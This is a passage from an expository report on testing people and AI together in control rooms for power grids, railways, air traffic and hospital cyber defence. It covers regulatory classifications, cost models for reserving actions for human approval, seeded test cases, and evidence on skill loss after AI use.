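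Operators have objectives that conflict. On the grid, they want to prevent overloads, use as much renewable energy as possible and keep their own workload manageable. Putting more aircraft in a sector increases capacity but also increases the controller's workload and the risk of a critical event. Two competent operators may therefore act differently on the same information. Disagreeing with an expert doesn't by itself make an operator wrong, so testers have to agree on how to weigh the objectives before the test.

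The time available varies widely. A railway emergency may need a decision within minutes, while air traffic supervisors can prepare for a planned military exercise an hour or two ahead. Mussi and colleagues describe how grid operators set a deadline for each possible action:

last time to decide = deadline for the effect − lead time of the action

Lead time is how long an action takes to work once someone starts it. The nuclear time margin measures the time left over for one action, but an operator with several options has a different deadline for choosing each. Some options may expire while she is still comparing them.

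The events that matter most, such as storms, major accidents and cyberattacks, are rare and can put a network in a state that hardly appears in its records. An AI trained on those records may therefore be least reliable when operators are busiest and most need help. Mussi and colleagues want AI to reduce the number of screens and tools operators have to watch, but warn that current decision-support systems often add monotonous monitoring instead.

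Several control rooms may have to act together. If a power line crosses a regional boundary, for example, an operator in one control room may need agreement from an operator in the other before switching it. The human-AI system then includes both rooms, and a test has to reproduce the telephone call between them, including the wait for an answer.

### AI for grids and railways in simulation

AI4REALNET, a European research project, is developing AI for control rooms in power, rail and air traffic. By September 2025 it had defined 12 test scenarios and 62 performance indicators and upgraded simulators for all three, according to *AI for REAL-world NETwork operation*, a summary on CORDIS, the European Commission's research site. Some of the project's software causes failures or imitates cyberattacks so that researchers can measure how well a network recovers. The project also has protocols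 for measuring operators' workload, trust in the AI and experience of using it.

The summary reports how well the algorithms performed. For example, an agent that learnt by imitation did better than others trained by deep reinforcement learning, a method based on trial and error. The summary gives no results for operators working with the agents, so it doesn't show whether the AI improved their decisions or reduced their workload.

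When an agent runs a simulated network by itself, every action takes effect without anyone's approval. Its score therefore describes a control room in which the operator approves everything immediately. A real operator may approve only part of a plan. If the AI plans to open one connection on the grid and then close another, and the operator allows only the first step, the grid may end up in a worse state than if she had approved or refused the whole plan. This problem would not show up in the agent's score or the operator's own record, so the test has to include plans that she can interrupt.

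A new train schedule may work if dispatchers adopt it at once, but fail if they spend five minutes checking it while trains keep moving. A test of dispatchers and AI together should therefore keep the trains running during the check, and compare the total delay with the delay when the same dispatchers use their present tools.

### AI agents take a trainee controller's exam

Project Bluebird has tested AI on clearances. It is a partnership between the University of Exeter, the Alan Turing Institute and NATS, which trains and employs British air traffic controllers. Carvell and colleagues gave two AI agents the practical exam from a five-month course for trainee controllers. The "human-in-the-loop" in their title refers to the examiners. No controller worked with the agents, so the study did not measure joint performance or a controller's workload.

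The agents are not language models. Hawk follows rules that its developers derived from training materials and interviews with experts. Falcon uses an optimisation algorithm to search for safe and efficient flight paths. Each agent controlled the traffic in three simulated exercises of 30 minutes. Instructors graded every exercise, and a certified assessor then judged each of four skills to be satisfactory (a pass) or unsatisfactory (a fail):

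| Agent and date of exam | Safety | Controlling | Planning | Coordination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon, January 2025 | Fail | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Hawk, January 2025 | Fail | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Hawk, August 2025 | Fail | Pass | Pass | Pass |

Hawk improved after its developers changed it in response to the assessor's comments. For example, it detected conflicts earlier and moved aircraft into position sooner. It still failed, because a candidate needs a satisfactory grade in every skill. The exam was also easier than a trainee's in some respects. The agents sent instructions through software instead of speaking to pilots, and the researchers fixed the agreements with neighbouring sectors in advance.

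Aircraft on the course must stay at least five nautical miles apart horizontally or 1,000 feet apart vertically. The assessor's comments record no breach of this minimum by either agent. But controllers must also *ensure* separation, meaning the aircraft would stay apart even if the controller gave no further instructions. The comments on Hawk list one unsafe clearance and six failures to ensure separation. A tester who counted only breaches would have given both agents a perfect safety score.

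Three exercises without a breach are also weak evidence. If the exercises were independent and typical, the 95 per cent upper bound on the share of exercises with a breach would be 1 − 0.05^(1/3), or 63 per cent. Failures to ensure separation are more common than breaches, so an assessor can learn more about them from a short test. But they are only a warning sign, because a controller may correct the problem before two aircraft get too close.

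Carvell and colleagues also checked whether instructors agreed. At least seven instructors independently scored each of 19 exercises, some controlled by trainees and some by agents. The average correlation between their rankings was 0.59, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. The researchers describe the agreement as strong, and the scores were about as consistent for agents as for people. But a correlation of 0.59 still allows considerable disagreement, so a joint test should have several instructors score each exercise.

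The exam does not show whether a controller would do better with Hawk than without it. If Hawk proposed clearances and she issued them, she would have to notice any that don't ensure separation. Checking a clearance might take as long as working out her own. Falcon could be harder to check, because it tends to look for highly optimised paths rather than the orderly, repeatable solutions that controllers learn. It might therefore be a worse assistant than Hawk, even if its paths saved more fuel.

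Testers could use the same exercises to answer these questions. Controllers would handle some exercises alone and others with an agent's proposals, including planted clearances that look efficient but don't ensure that aircraft stay far enough apart. Assessors would score the traffic without knowing whether the controller had the agent's help. Testers could also ask controllers to rate their workload, and could time their answers to routine calls from pilots, since slower answers may show that checking the AI takes too much attention.

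### How Europe's aviation regulator classifies AI

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency, EASA (2026), classifies AI by how it divides authority with people. It summarised its four levels in a paper for a conference of Asia-Pacific aviation authorities in September. The paper also lists questions about human factors, but doesn't assign them to levels. The last column below applies those questions to each division of authority:

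| Level | What the AI does | What evidence about people should show |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Gathers and analyses information, with no direct contact with the user and no link to decisions | That the output does not influence decisions indirectly |
| 1 | Helps a person gather information, analyse it or decide | That she notices wrong or missing advice and understands the explanations |
| 2 | Decides or acts automatically under human oversight | That she detects mistakes and can override them in time |
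| 3 | Operates with little or no human intervention in real time | Who is responsible, and whether anyone can recover the operation if the AI fails |

Under this scheme, an agent that only suggests clearances would be at Level 1. Hawk controlled the traffic alone in the Bluebird exam, so its grades don't provide the evidence about people that a Level 1 application would need.

The amount of evidence needed depends on the effect on safety as well as the level, according to Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, a trade article that quotes the agency. An AI that only recommends clearances could therefore need stronger evidence than one that automatically performs a harmless task.

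EASA wants the evidence to reflect both the risk and how much people rely on the AI. It suggests that an AI tool used by an approved aviation organisation may not need formal qualification if someone fully and independently verifies the tool's output. That makes sense only if the verification works, so the organisation has to measure the verifier's wrong approval rate. If an engineer approves 30 per cent of the tool's errors, the organisation can't treat the output as fully verified.

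EASA also writes that putting a person "in the loop" is not enough. It suggests that authorities ask whether the person's expected role is realistic in normal and abnormal operations, and how the applicant has dealt with alerts, explanations, overrides and training. An applicant could answer these questions on paper, but a simulator trial with working controllers would be much better evidence.

The classification is still developing. In June, EASA (2026) published its latest technical guidance on AI, Proposed Issue 03 of its concept paper, for consultation until 12 August. This version adds Level 3, which includes operations where the person is remote or absent. In November 2025, the agency published a separate proposal for detailed specifications, which covers Levels 1 and 2, according to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*. A second proposal is meant to connect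 those specifications to the rules for each part of aviation.

### Guidance for computers that run physical processes

Power grids and railways depend on operational technology, the computers and devices that monitor and control physical equipment. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* gives advice on using AI in these systems. CISA, the American cyber security agency, published it on 3 December 2025 with eight partner agencies from the United States and six other countries.

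The agencies expect predictive models, which might detect early signs of a fault in sensor data, to work close to the equipment, and large language models to work mostly in business systems. They say language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in operational technology, because they can invent plausible but false information. CyberScoop's *New cybersecurity guidance paves the way for AI in critical infrastructure*, an opinion piece, leaves out the "not" in one sentence but later quotes the advice correctly.

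CISA recommends limiting active control of equipment by any kind of AI without a person in the loop. It cites safety and delay, since an AI may respond too slowly for a process with strict timing. A person in the loop doesn't remove that delay and may add to it. CISA also wants a failsafe that returns the process to conventional automation or manual control.

Their most useful advice for operators is to train staff to check the AI's output against other sources, such as a separate temperature sensor, a voltage reading or their own senses. This reduces dependence, because staff who rely on the same faulty sensor as the AI will probably repeat its mistake. Staff also need to know what to do when another source disagrees with the AI, and a test should check whether they do it.

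CISA warns that operators who rely heavily on AI may miss safety information that the AI misses, and may lose the skills they need when it fails. False alarms can distract them and lead to further errors. An organisation can test for lost skills by switching off the AI during a simulator exercise and comparing the operators' performance with their results from before they started using it.

The guidance includes a fictional plan for an AI that predicts generator failures 30 days ahead. The plan's targets are 25 per cent less downtime, 15 per cent lower maintenance costs and a 10 per cent improvement in the equipment's overall effectiveness. These are outcomes of the whole human-AI system, which makes them better targets than the model's accuracy. But the plan's only target for false alarms is that they be "rare", with no number, and none of the targets measures whether maintenance crews still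 find faults that the AI did not predict.

### Choosing an action before a line overloads

A grid operator could test an AI assistant in a simulator with cases like the following, in which all the figures are illustrative. During a storm, one power line fails and its load moves to a second line. The second line now carries 115 per cent of its normal limit and will disconnect in 20 minutes. Three minutes after the failure, the AI offers three remedial actions:

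| Action | Lead time | Last time to decide | Load on the line afterwards | Cost of the action | Supply lost if another line fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switch connections at a substation | 2 min | Minute 18 | 88% | €0 | 400 MWh |
| Redispatch power stations | 12 min | Minute 8 | 94% | €30,000 | 0 MWh |
| Discharge a battery | 1 min | Minute 19 | 98% | €5,000 | 150 MWh |

The AI puts switching first because it leaves the lowest load on the line. But that is not the best measure of the grid's condition, because another line could fail. The tester instead calculates

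expected cost = cost of the action + p × cost of the supply lost if another line fails

where p is the probability of another failure. In the storm, p is two per cent, and each megawatt-hour (MWh) of lost supply costs €10,000. The expected cost is €80,000 for switching, €30,000 for redispatch and €35,000 for the battery. On a calm day with a probability of 0.1 per cent, switching would cost only €4,000 and would be the best choice. An operator who knows that the storm is getting worse may therefore have good reason to overrule the AI.

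She also has to choose in time. If she needs four minutes to check each action in her simulator and follows the AI's order, she finishes checking redispatch at minute 11, three minutes too late to use it. If she starts with redispatch, she finishes checking it at minute 7. The AI could help by displaying the deadline for choosing each option, even if it ranks them in the same order.

The tester scores the resulting grid state by calculating, for each of the other lines, what would happen if it failed. Running the simulation onwards would reveal little, because in most runs no other line fails and a fragile grid looks as good as a robust one. Late decisions need no separate penalty, because delay removes the better options. After minute 8 the best remaining option is the battery, and after minute 19 nothing on the list can prevent the line from disconnecting.

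In other cases, all three options are poor. Suppose the AI's data shows a circuit breaker as closed when it is open, and the three actions it proposes have expected costs of €500,000, €600,000 and €700,000. Having a factory reduce its consumption under an existing contract would cost €60,000, but this isn't on the list. If the operator were graded only on whether she picked the best of the three, she would get full marks for an action that cost €440,000 more than necessary. She therefore needs her usual tools and the freedom to enter her own action. She might discover the error by comparing the AI's data with a current reading from the substation.

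The test should also include cases in which the options are poor but nothing better exists, such as when the only way to prevent a large blackout is to disconnect some customers now. An operator who rejects the listed options and keeps searching loses time and may make the outage worse. Without such cases, participants could learn to assume that a better option exists whenever the listed ones look bad.

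Operators handle comparable cases with the AI and with their present tools. The results might be:

| Type of case | Share of real cases | Average expected cost without AI | Average expected cost with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's first option is the best | 90% | €60,000 | €35,000 |
| Best option is lower on the list | 8% | €60,000 | €90,000 |
| All three options are poor | 2% | €100,000 | €900,000 |
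| Average weighted by share | | €60,800 | €56,700 |

On average, the AI saves about €4,000 per case. But it would do more harm than good if cases with only poor options made up more than about 2.5 per cent of the total, replacing cases of the first type. Records are unlikely to show whether the share is above that level. Eight such cases among 400 past overloads would give an estimate of 2 per cent, with a 95 per cent interval from about 1 to 4 per cent.

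The grid operator would learn more by reducing the harm in those cases than by trying to count them precisely. It could have the AI warn the control-room operator when none of its options keeps the grid within its limits. In the case of the wrongly recorded breaker, that warning would not appear if the AI calculated that the options were safe. For such errors, the software could compare its model of the grid with live measurements before offering any options, and show the control-room operator where the two disagree.

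## Deciding which actions stay reserved, and testing again

The grid operator could reduce its risk with better software, but other tests will raise doubts about whether an action should be reserved for people. In a trial like the four hospitals', the AI might contain more attacks by isolating servers on its own than analysts do with its help, because analysts take minutes to read each report and refuse some correct recommendations. The hospitals would then have to decide whether to keep reserving that step for analysts.

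### Arguments against relying on a person

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), Ben Green criticises policies that let governments use algorithms on condition that people oversee them. He argues that most of the evidence suggests people can't provide the protection these policies promise against an algorithm's errors, biases and inflexibility. He also warns that assuming they can creates a false sense of security and makes vendors and policymakers less accountable for harm. If the hospital's AI caused a wrongful isolation, its vendor and the managers who bought it could both point out that an analyst had approved the isolation.

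The analyst, who has 90 seconds and only the AI's summary, would then be in what Madeleine Elish calls a "moral crumple zone". *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) introduced the term for cases in which people hold someone responsible who had little control over an automated system. Her examples include the operators at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In Elish's analogy (quoted by EPIC, an organisation that promotes ethnography), the operator absorbs the blame and protects the technology. The log records that the analyst approved the isolation, but not whether she could have known it was wrong.

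Neither argument shows that reserving a particular action for people fails. Green generalises across many systems, and people and AI together did better than either alone in some experiments, such as the one with bird images. Elish studied accidents, and an operator who prevents one rarely appears in an accident report.

### Arguments for keeping one

A second check is most valuable when nobody can undo a mistake, but only if the check stops mistakes. An engineer who approves 90 per cent of wrongful plant shutdowns prevents only a tenth of the harm, however severe that harm is. Waiting for the check can also do irreversible harm, for example if an intruder copies patients' records while the analyst reads the AI's report.

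Accountability is a weaker reason for requiring a person's approval than it seems. If the analyst lacks the time or information to judge a recommendation, her approval gives the hospital someone to blame but no better control. Simply removing the approval may leave nobody responsible. The hospital could instead hold a named manager responsible for letting the AI isolate servers, for the tests that supported this decision and for withdrawing the permission if results get worse. That manager would have more control over the risk than an analyst who approves one command at a time.

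People may also cope better than the AI with situations that nobody has tested. The analyst might know about a new backup service that appears in none of the AI's data. But the situation is new to her too, and she may be out of practice. The hospital can partly test this argument by staging incidents unlike any it has tried the AI on. If analysts do better than the AI on these but worse on routine incidents, the hospital could keep the action reserved for people only in unusual incidents. It would then need a reliable way to recognise them, because an AI may not detect that a case is unfamiliar.

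The remaining argument concerns errors that every copy of a model shares. An expert quoted by the Science Media Centre, a British press office for science, described the worry that a biased AI could make mistakes "at a massive scale if left unsupervised". Suppose 100 hospitals use the same AI and it wrongly isolates a server in two per cent of similar alerts. If the errors are independent and every hospital receives such an alert on the same night, about two will lose their medication records. If the copies always err together, all 100 will lose theirs on one such night in 50, and none will on the others. The average is the same, but neighbouring hospitals can't help each other when they have all lost their records.

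A hundred analysts are unlikely to make the same mistake on the same night unless they all rely on the same convincing report. The strength of this argument therefore depends on how much each analyst's errors depend on the AI's, and a joint test can measure that.

### The cost of each incident

An organisation can compare the two arrangements by estimating the expected cost of an incident:

expected cost = rate of wrongful actions × cost of a wrongful action + cost of delay

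Suppose that the AI acting alone takes a wrongful action in 2 per cent of incidents. When a person has to approve the action, the rate falls to 0.5 per cent, but the delay costs an average of €5,000 per incident. The table compares isolating a machine with shutting down a chemical plant:

| | Isolating a machine | Shutting down a plant |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of a wrongful action | €200,000 | €10 million |
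| Expected cost, AI alone | €4,000 | €200,000 |
| Expected cost, with a person | €1,000 + €5,000 = €6,000 | €50,000 + €5,000 = €55,000 |

The person prevents three quarters of wrongful actions in both cases. For the machine, this saves €3,000 per incident, less than the delay costs. For the plant, it saves €150,000. At these rates, the person's approval is worth its delay whenever a wrongful action costs more than

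€5,000 / (0.02 − 0.005) ≈ €333,000

A hospital could therefore let the AI isolate office servers but still let only people isolate the medication server, if wrongly isolating it would cost more than €333,000.

The cost of delay may also differ between actions. If toxic gas is leaking, a few minutes' delay in shutting down the plant could cost far more than €5,000. The AI alone would be cheaper if the delay cost more than €150,000 on average.

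### What the averages leave out

A low average cost can hide a rare disaster. Suppose that in one incident out of 2,000, the AI alone would isolate every clinical server, which would cost €10 million. This adds €5,000 to its expected cost per incident, for a total of €9,000. If an analyst would stop four out of five of these mass isolations, the remaining ones add only €1,000 to the expected cost with a person, for a total of €7,000, so reserving the action is now cheaper.

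A test is unlikely to establish how rare a mass isolation is. By the formula for the upper bound, the hospital would need about 6,000 incidents without one to show with 95 per cent confidence that the rate is below one in 2,000. The hospital could more easily set the network equipment to block the isolation of a second clinical server until a person approves it. That would limit the damage and still let the AI isolate the first server without delay.

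Ordinary error rates are uncertain too. If a test finds ten wrongful actions in 500 incidents, the estimate is two per cent, with a 95 per cent interval from about 1 to 3.6 per cent. For isolating a machine, the AI alone is cheaper only if its error rate is below three per cent, which falls inside the interval, so the test leaves open which option is cheaper. For the plant, the rate would have to be below 0.55 per cent, which is below the whole interval. More testing could therefore change the decision about the machine but probably not the one about the plant. A mistaken choice about the machine would also cost fairly little, since at an error rate of 3.6 per cent the AI alone would cost €7,200, only €1,200 more than with a person.

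The comparison also leaves out correct recommendations that the person refuses. If she refuses one in every 100 incidents, and the intruder then does €300,000 of damage, the average cost per incident with a person rises by €3,000. A figure in euros may also be a poor measure of harm to patients. Managers who don't want to put a price on a missed dose can first set a limit on such harm, then choose the cheapest arrangement that stays within it.

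### Changing the step

A poor result for the current approval step doesn't mean the organisation has to choose between keeping it and removing it. The table adds three other arrangements to the same example. All the new figures are assumptions, and a test would have to replace them:

| Arrangement | Wrongful actions | Cost of delay | Isolating a machine | Shutting down a plant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
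| AI acts alone | 2% | €0 | €4,000 | €200,000 |
| Person approves, current display | 0.5% | €5,000 | €6,000 | €55,000 |
| Person approves, better display | 0.5% | €2,500 | €3,500 | €52,500 |
| Person judges first, then sees the AI's answer | 0.2% | €8,000 | €8,400 | €28,000 |
| Person works without AI | 1% | €7,000 | €9,000 | €107,000 |

A better display could save time by putting the decisive log entry next to the recommendation, with the server's full name and the effect of isolating it. In the example, halving the delay would make reserving the action for people cheaper than letting the AI act alone. But a display that speeds up approval may also make people less careful. If wrongful isolations rose from 0.5 to 0.8 per cent, the cost would be €4,100 and reserving the action would no longer be cheaper.

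Judging first makes people less dependent on the AI but takes longer. It is the best choice for the plant, where each prevented error saves far more than at the machine, for which it is nearly the worst choice. The organisation could also have people judge first only for the most expensive actions, or only when they have enough time.

An AI can sometimes take the safer action without a person's approval, as when an airport searches every bag that sets off an alarm. In the hospital, no single action is safe for every server. Isolating the medication server can harm patients, and so can leaving an intruder on it. For an office laptop, isolating it by mistake usually does less harm than leaving it connected by mistake.

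Another option is to move the reservation to a later step. The AI could isolate the machine immediately, and an analyst would then have ten minutes to decide whether to keep it offline. Suppose she reverses three quarters of the wrongful isolations in that time, and each of these costs €20,000 instead of €200,000. The expected cost is

1.5% × €20,000 + 0.5% × €200,000 = €1,300

That is less than any arrangement in the table, because the AI acts without delay and the person can still correct most of its mistakes. This arrangement would not work for a plant that takes days to restart. The hospital would also have to test whether analysts reverse a mistaken isolation as readily as they would refuse one, because an analyst may hesitate to reconnect a server that the AI has labelled dangerous.

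Withdrawing the AI makes sense if people do better without it and no redesign changes that. In the table, people do worse without the AI for both actions. An organisation can also withdraw the AI for just one kind of case, as the hospital might for slow data thefts.

### When the law requires a person

Where the law reserves an action for people, the organisation can't choose the first row of the table, so it aims for the safest system the law allows. If a law required a person to approve every isolation, the better display would be the best remaining option for the machine. For the plant, having the person judge first would be best with or without such a law.

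Laws usually leave much of the design open. They may specify who decides but not whether that person sees the AI's answer first, how much evidence they get, or who covers their other duties. An organisation can change the last three to reduce errors and delay.

Even when the law reserves an action for people, results for the AI alone are useful because organisations can compare them with results for the best lawful arrangement. If more attacks spread under that arrangement, organisations can take the evidence to the regulator. The regulator might then limit the requirement to actions where people improve the results, or allow the AI to act first under conditions that the test supports. Until the rule changes, organisations have to comply, and the people who approve the actions should not be held responsible for delays it causes.

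### Changes that require a new test

Test results apply to the system that was tested. Congress's auditor, the GAO, criticised the Transportation Security Administration (TSA) for assessing airport body scanners without their operators. The scanners' software marks possible threats on an outline of a passenger, and an operator has to resolve each one. The GAO recommended that the TSA measure the technology and its operators together before buying the next generation of scanners. The Department of Homeland Security agreed, and in June 2015 the TSA provided documents about its operational tests of the new scanners.

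A new machine is an obvious reason to test again, but smaller changes can also make old results unreliable:

| Change | Results that may no longer hold | What to repeat |
|---|---|---|
| New model version or new instructions to the AI | Which mistakes the AI makes and how convincing they look | Run the AI on old cases, then test people on its new kinds of mistake |
| New display or approval procedure | Wrong approvals, wrong rejections and response times | Test people and AI together on fresh cases |
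| New or fewer staff | Response times and waits, and how much people differ | Time a busy shift and test the newcomers |
| New methods of attack | The AI's miss rate and the share of each type of case | Stage the new attacks and reweight the old results |
| No known change | How carefully people check and what they can do alone | Seeded cases in live work and practice without the AI |

The hospital doesn't need to repeat every test after every change. For example, a new model version doesn't affect how long the backup team takes to answer the phone. But it should repeat the test with people even if the AI's accuracy score is unchanged, because the new model's mistakes may be harder to spot.

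Some vendors update their models with little notice. The hospital's contract could require the vendor to announce updates and to keep the old version available until analysts have tested the new one. If that isn't possible, the hospital could temporarily go back to a stricter form of reservation, such as having analysts judge every alert before they see the AI's answer.

The hospital should also decide in advance which result would change the reservation. In the example with the better display, the reservation costs less than the AI alone as long as wrongful isolations stay below 0.75 per cent. If the AI is wrong two per cent of the time and every wrongful isolation comes from an analyst approving a wrong recommendation, analysts reach that limit when they approve 37.5 per cent of the wrong recommendations. At the plant, an engineer could approve more than 97 per cent of the AI's wrong recommendations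 and still save more than her delay costs.

### Seeded cases at airports

The hospital has to measure wrong approvals in live work to find out whether analysts have reached such a limit. Airports have done something similar for more than 20 years with threat image projection, software that inserts artificial X-ray images of weapons and bombs among the images of real luggage and records whether the screener notices them. *Using threat image projection data for assessing individual screener performance* (Hofer and Schwaninger, 2005) explains that the software adds an artificial weapon or bomb to the image of a passenger's real cabin bag, while for checked luggage it can show an artificial image of a whole bag. A message tells the screener when she finds or misses an artificial threat, or reports a threat when there was no artificial one. After she finds an artificial threat in a cabin bag,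 she has to check the real bag again without it.

The messages provide the feedback that most experiments with AI lack. The artificial threats also make threats less rare, which helps because people are more likely to miss rare targets. The measured detection rate therefore applies to screeners who see threats regularly, and it may overstate how well they would do if the airport stopped inserting artificial ones.

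The share of threats a screener finds, her hit rate, isn't enough to judge her. She could achieve a perfect score by rejecting every bag. In Hofer and Schwaninger's cabin-bag study, the share of bags without an artificial threat that screeners rejected varied from 0 to 19 per cent. The researchers recommend measures that combine hits and false alarms, such as

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

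Here z converts a percentage into its position on a standard bell curve. Suppose two analysts each refuse 80 per cent of the AI's wrong recommendations, but one refuses 2 per cent of the correct ones and the other 19 per cent. Their d′ scores are 2.9 and 1.7, so the first is much better at telling correct recommendations from wrong ones. To calculate these scores, the hospital has to seed both kinds. Airports can do the same for checked luggage by inserting images of harmless bags, which made up half of the artificial images in Hofer and Schwaninger's study.

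### How many seeded cases a score needs

Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025), in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, analysed about 1.2 million artificial threats shown to 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. They estimated reliability, the share of the variation in screeners' scores that reflects differences in skill rather than chance. Reliability reached 0.7 after about 100 artificial threats per screener, provided the average hit rate was below 90 per cent.

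A reliability of 0.7 is enough to compare groups, but Buser and colleagues advise at least 0.8 if a score has consequences for the screener, such as compulsory retraining. Their data fitted the Spearman–Brown formula, which predicts the reliability, r₂, of a test k times as long as one with reliability r₁:

r₂ = kr₁ / (1 + (k − 1)r₁)

By this formula, raising the reliability from 0.7 to 0.9 takes almost four times as many cases.

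The hospital will struggle to show each analyst even 100 seeded errors. Suppose its AI makes 100 recommendations a month to isolate a server, and the hospital adds three wrong ones, about the same proportion as at Buser's airport. If ten analysts share them equally, each will take almost 28 years to see 100. The hospital can still measure the analysts as a group. Together they will see 36 seeded errors in a year, and if they approve nine, the estimated wrong approval rate is 25 per cent. But even if the judgements are independent, the 95 per cent interval runs from about 12 to 42 per cent, which includes the limit of 37.5 per cent. The hospital would need several years of results, other hospitals' results or extra simulator sessions. An analyst who reviews 40 requests an hour to block an internet address would see 100 seeded errors in about 83 hours.

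A set of seeded cases can become less useful over time, as it did at the airport Buser and colleagues studied. The average hit rate there rose over the four years, perhaps because screeners improved or because they recognised the images. As more screeners approached a perfect score, it became harder to tell them apart, and the number of images needed for a reliability of 0.7 rose from 93 to 189. Buser and colleagues recommend replacing the easiest images when the average approaches 90 per cent. The hospital should similarly add mistakes that the current version of its AI has made.

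Screeners also sometimes find artificial threat images unrealistic, as they did with about a third of the images in an earlier study that Buser and colleagues cite. Buser and colleagues checked whether scores on artificial images still predicted performance in covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through the checkpoint. A screener whose hit rate on artificial images was one standard deviation higher had about 1.5 times the odds of passing a covert test. But screeners found a smaller share of the items in covert tests than on the artificial images, so a score of 90 per cent doesn't mean that a screener finds 90 per cent of real threats.

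Buser and colleagues want airports to keep using covert tests because screeners who see threats only as artificial images may assume that a bag is safe once the software reports that it contains no artificial threat. The hospital could similarly hire security testers to attack a real but unimportant server without warning the analysts, and then measure the whole response, including the phone calls.

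### Using seeded cases safely in a SOC

A seeded case at the hospital must never cut off a real server. When an analyst approves a seeded recommendation, software has to intercept the command before it reaches the network, then tell her it was a test. The hospital should stop seeding during a real attack and warn the backup team that some calls may concern tests. Airport screeners know about the artificial threats, and the hospital should likewise tell analysts that it seeds cases, without saying when.

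Analysts might start to assume that any strange recommendation is a test. If so, they could reject a correct but unusual one, or lose time looking for signs that it is artificial. The hospital can check for this by comparing response times and wrong rejections before and after it introduces seeding.

Someone also has to collect the results. In another review, the GAO found that some American airports had not submitted complete results from threat image projection to the TSA's national database, which limited the TSA's ability to use them to improve training. In October 2016, the TSA issued new procedures for collecting the results.

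Hospitals with similar AI systems could share seeded cases as well as results. *Threat image projection library software*, from Britain's Department for Transport, lists a set of artificial threat images approved for aviation screening equipment. A shared set would be cheaper than each hospital writing its own, but the hospitals would have to update it often and keep it secret from analysts and attackers.

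### Detection after exposure to AI

Seeded cases measure how people work with the AI, but not whether they can still do the job when it fails. The best-known evidence on this comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to look for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. The AI marks possible growths on the screen.

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that introduced such an AI in late 2021. Afterwards, the AI was on or off depending on the date. The researchers compared examinations without AI from the three months before its introduction with examinations without AI from the three months after:

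| Examinations | Number | Share with at least one adenoma found |
|---|---|---|
| Before the AI arrived | 795 | 28.4% |
| Afterwards, AI off | 648 | 22.4% |
| Afterwards, AI on | 734 | 25.3% |

Detection without AI fell by six percentage points, with a 95 per cent interval from 1.6 to 10.5 points. The fall remained after adjusting for the patients' age and sex. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that doctors who are used to the AI's help may become less motivated and focused without it.

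The results also show why an organisation needs to measure performance before it introduces an AI. After the introduction, the share of patients in whom doctors found adenomas was 2.9 percentage points higher with the AI than without it. Even with the AI, the share was 3.1 points lower than before the introduction, although this difference may be due to chance. A hospital that compared only AI days with other days might count the 2.9 points as a benefit and not notice that detection without the AI had fallen, perhaps partly because of the AI.

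However, the study was observational. It used existing records and did not randomly assign doctors or centres to use AI, so something else may have caused the fall. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, which freed the centres to examine more patients from their waiting lists. The number of examinations rose from 795 before the AI to 1,382 after. Busier doctors may have examined each patient less thoroughly, but the researchers had no data on how long doctors spent looking. The average number of advanced adenomas found per examination did not change, though these are less common and harder to compare. According to Science Media Centre España's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), the clinical AI researcher Venet Osmani also warned against concluding that AI alone had caused a loss of skill.

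Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) offer a different interpretation in a letter to the journal, *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*. Doctors who can rely on an AI to spot growths may practise spotting them less and pay more attention to other parts of the job, such as exposing the whole bowel wall. Van de Sande and colleagues consider this harmful only if the institution doesn't preserve the skills people need when the AI is absent or wrong. Budzyń and two co-authors reply that their own study is a source of hypotheses, and they call for trials to find out whether the effect is real.

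A later trial in Norway found no clear loss of skill. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The six experienced doctors found a growth of at least five millimetres in 28.3 per cent of examinations before the AI, 26.7 per cent with it and 27.2 per cent after its removal. For the seven less experienced doctors, the figures were 31.9, 39.5 and 36.3 per cent. After adjusting for differences between patients, the researchers found no significant change between the two periods without AI in either group.

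A finding of no significant change does not rule out a loss of skill. For the experienced doctors, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the odds ratio after the AI's removal was 0.76 to 1.12, and at the lower end their rate would have fallen from 28.3 to about 23 per cent. The trial also took several years, so ordinary gains in experience could have hidden a loss of skill, especially among the less experienced doctors.

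The two studies also measured different things, since the Polish doctors worked without the AI on some days and with it on others, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it altogether. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the effect may fade once the AI is gone, in which case both results could be right. A third study, by Okumura and colleagues, found no decline either, but in *Reply to Henry and East* they write that the studies differ too much for a firm conclusion. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of lost skill only in the Polish study.

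### Checking that people can work without the AI

The Polish design is closer to what the hospital's security team would face in an outage. If the AI fails on a Tuesday night, the analyst will have used it on Monday and had no time to recover any lost skills.

Van de Sande and colleagues recommend scheduling periods of work or simulation with the AI off, and auditing performance with and without it separately. Every three months, the hospital could give each analyst a few simulated attacks to handle without the AI. In some simulations, the AI should shut off partway through without warning, because an analyst who knows in advance may prepare. The test should also include practical steps, such as finding the original logs and opening the network console without the AI's interface.

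A loss of skill doesn't necessarily make the AI a bad choice. Suppose that analysts missed 20 per cent of attacks before the hospital had the AI, and now miss 15.9 per cent with it and 26 per cent when it is off. If the AI is unavailable two per cent of the time, they miss about 16.1 per cent overall. The hospital would be worse off than before only if the AI were unavailable more than about 40 per cent of the time.

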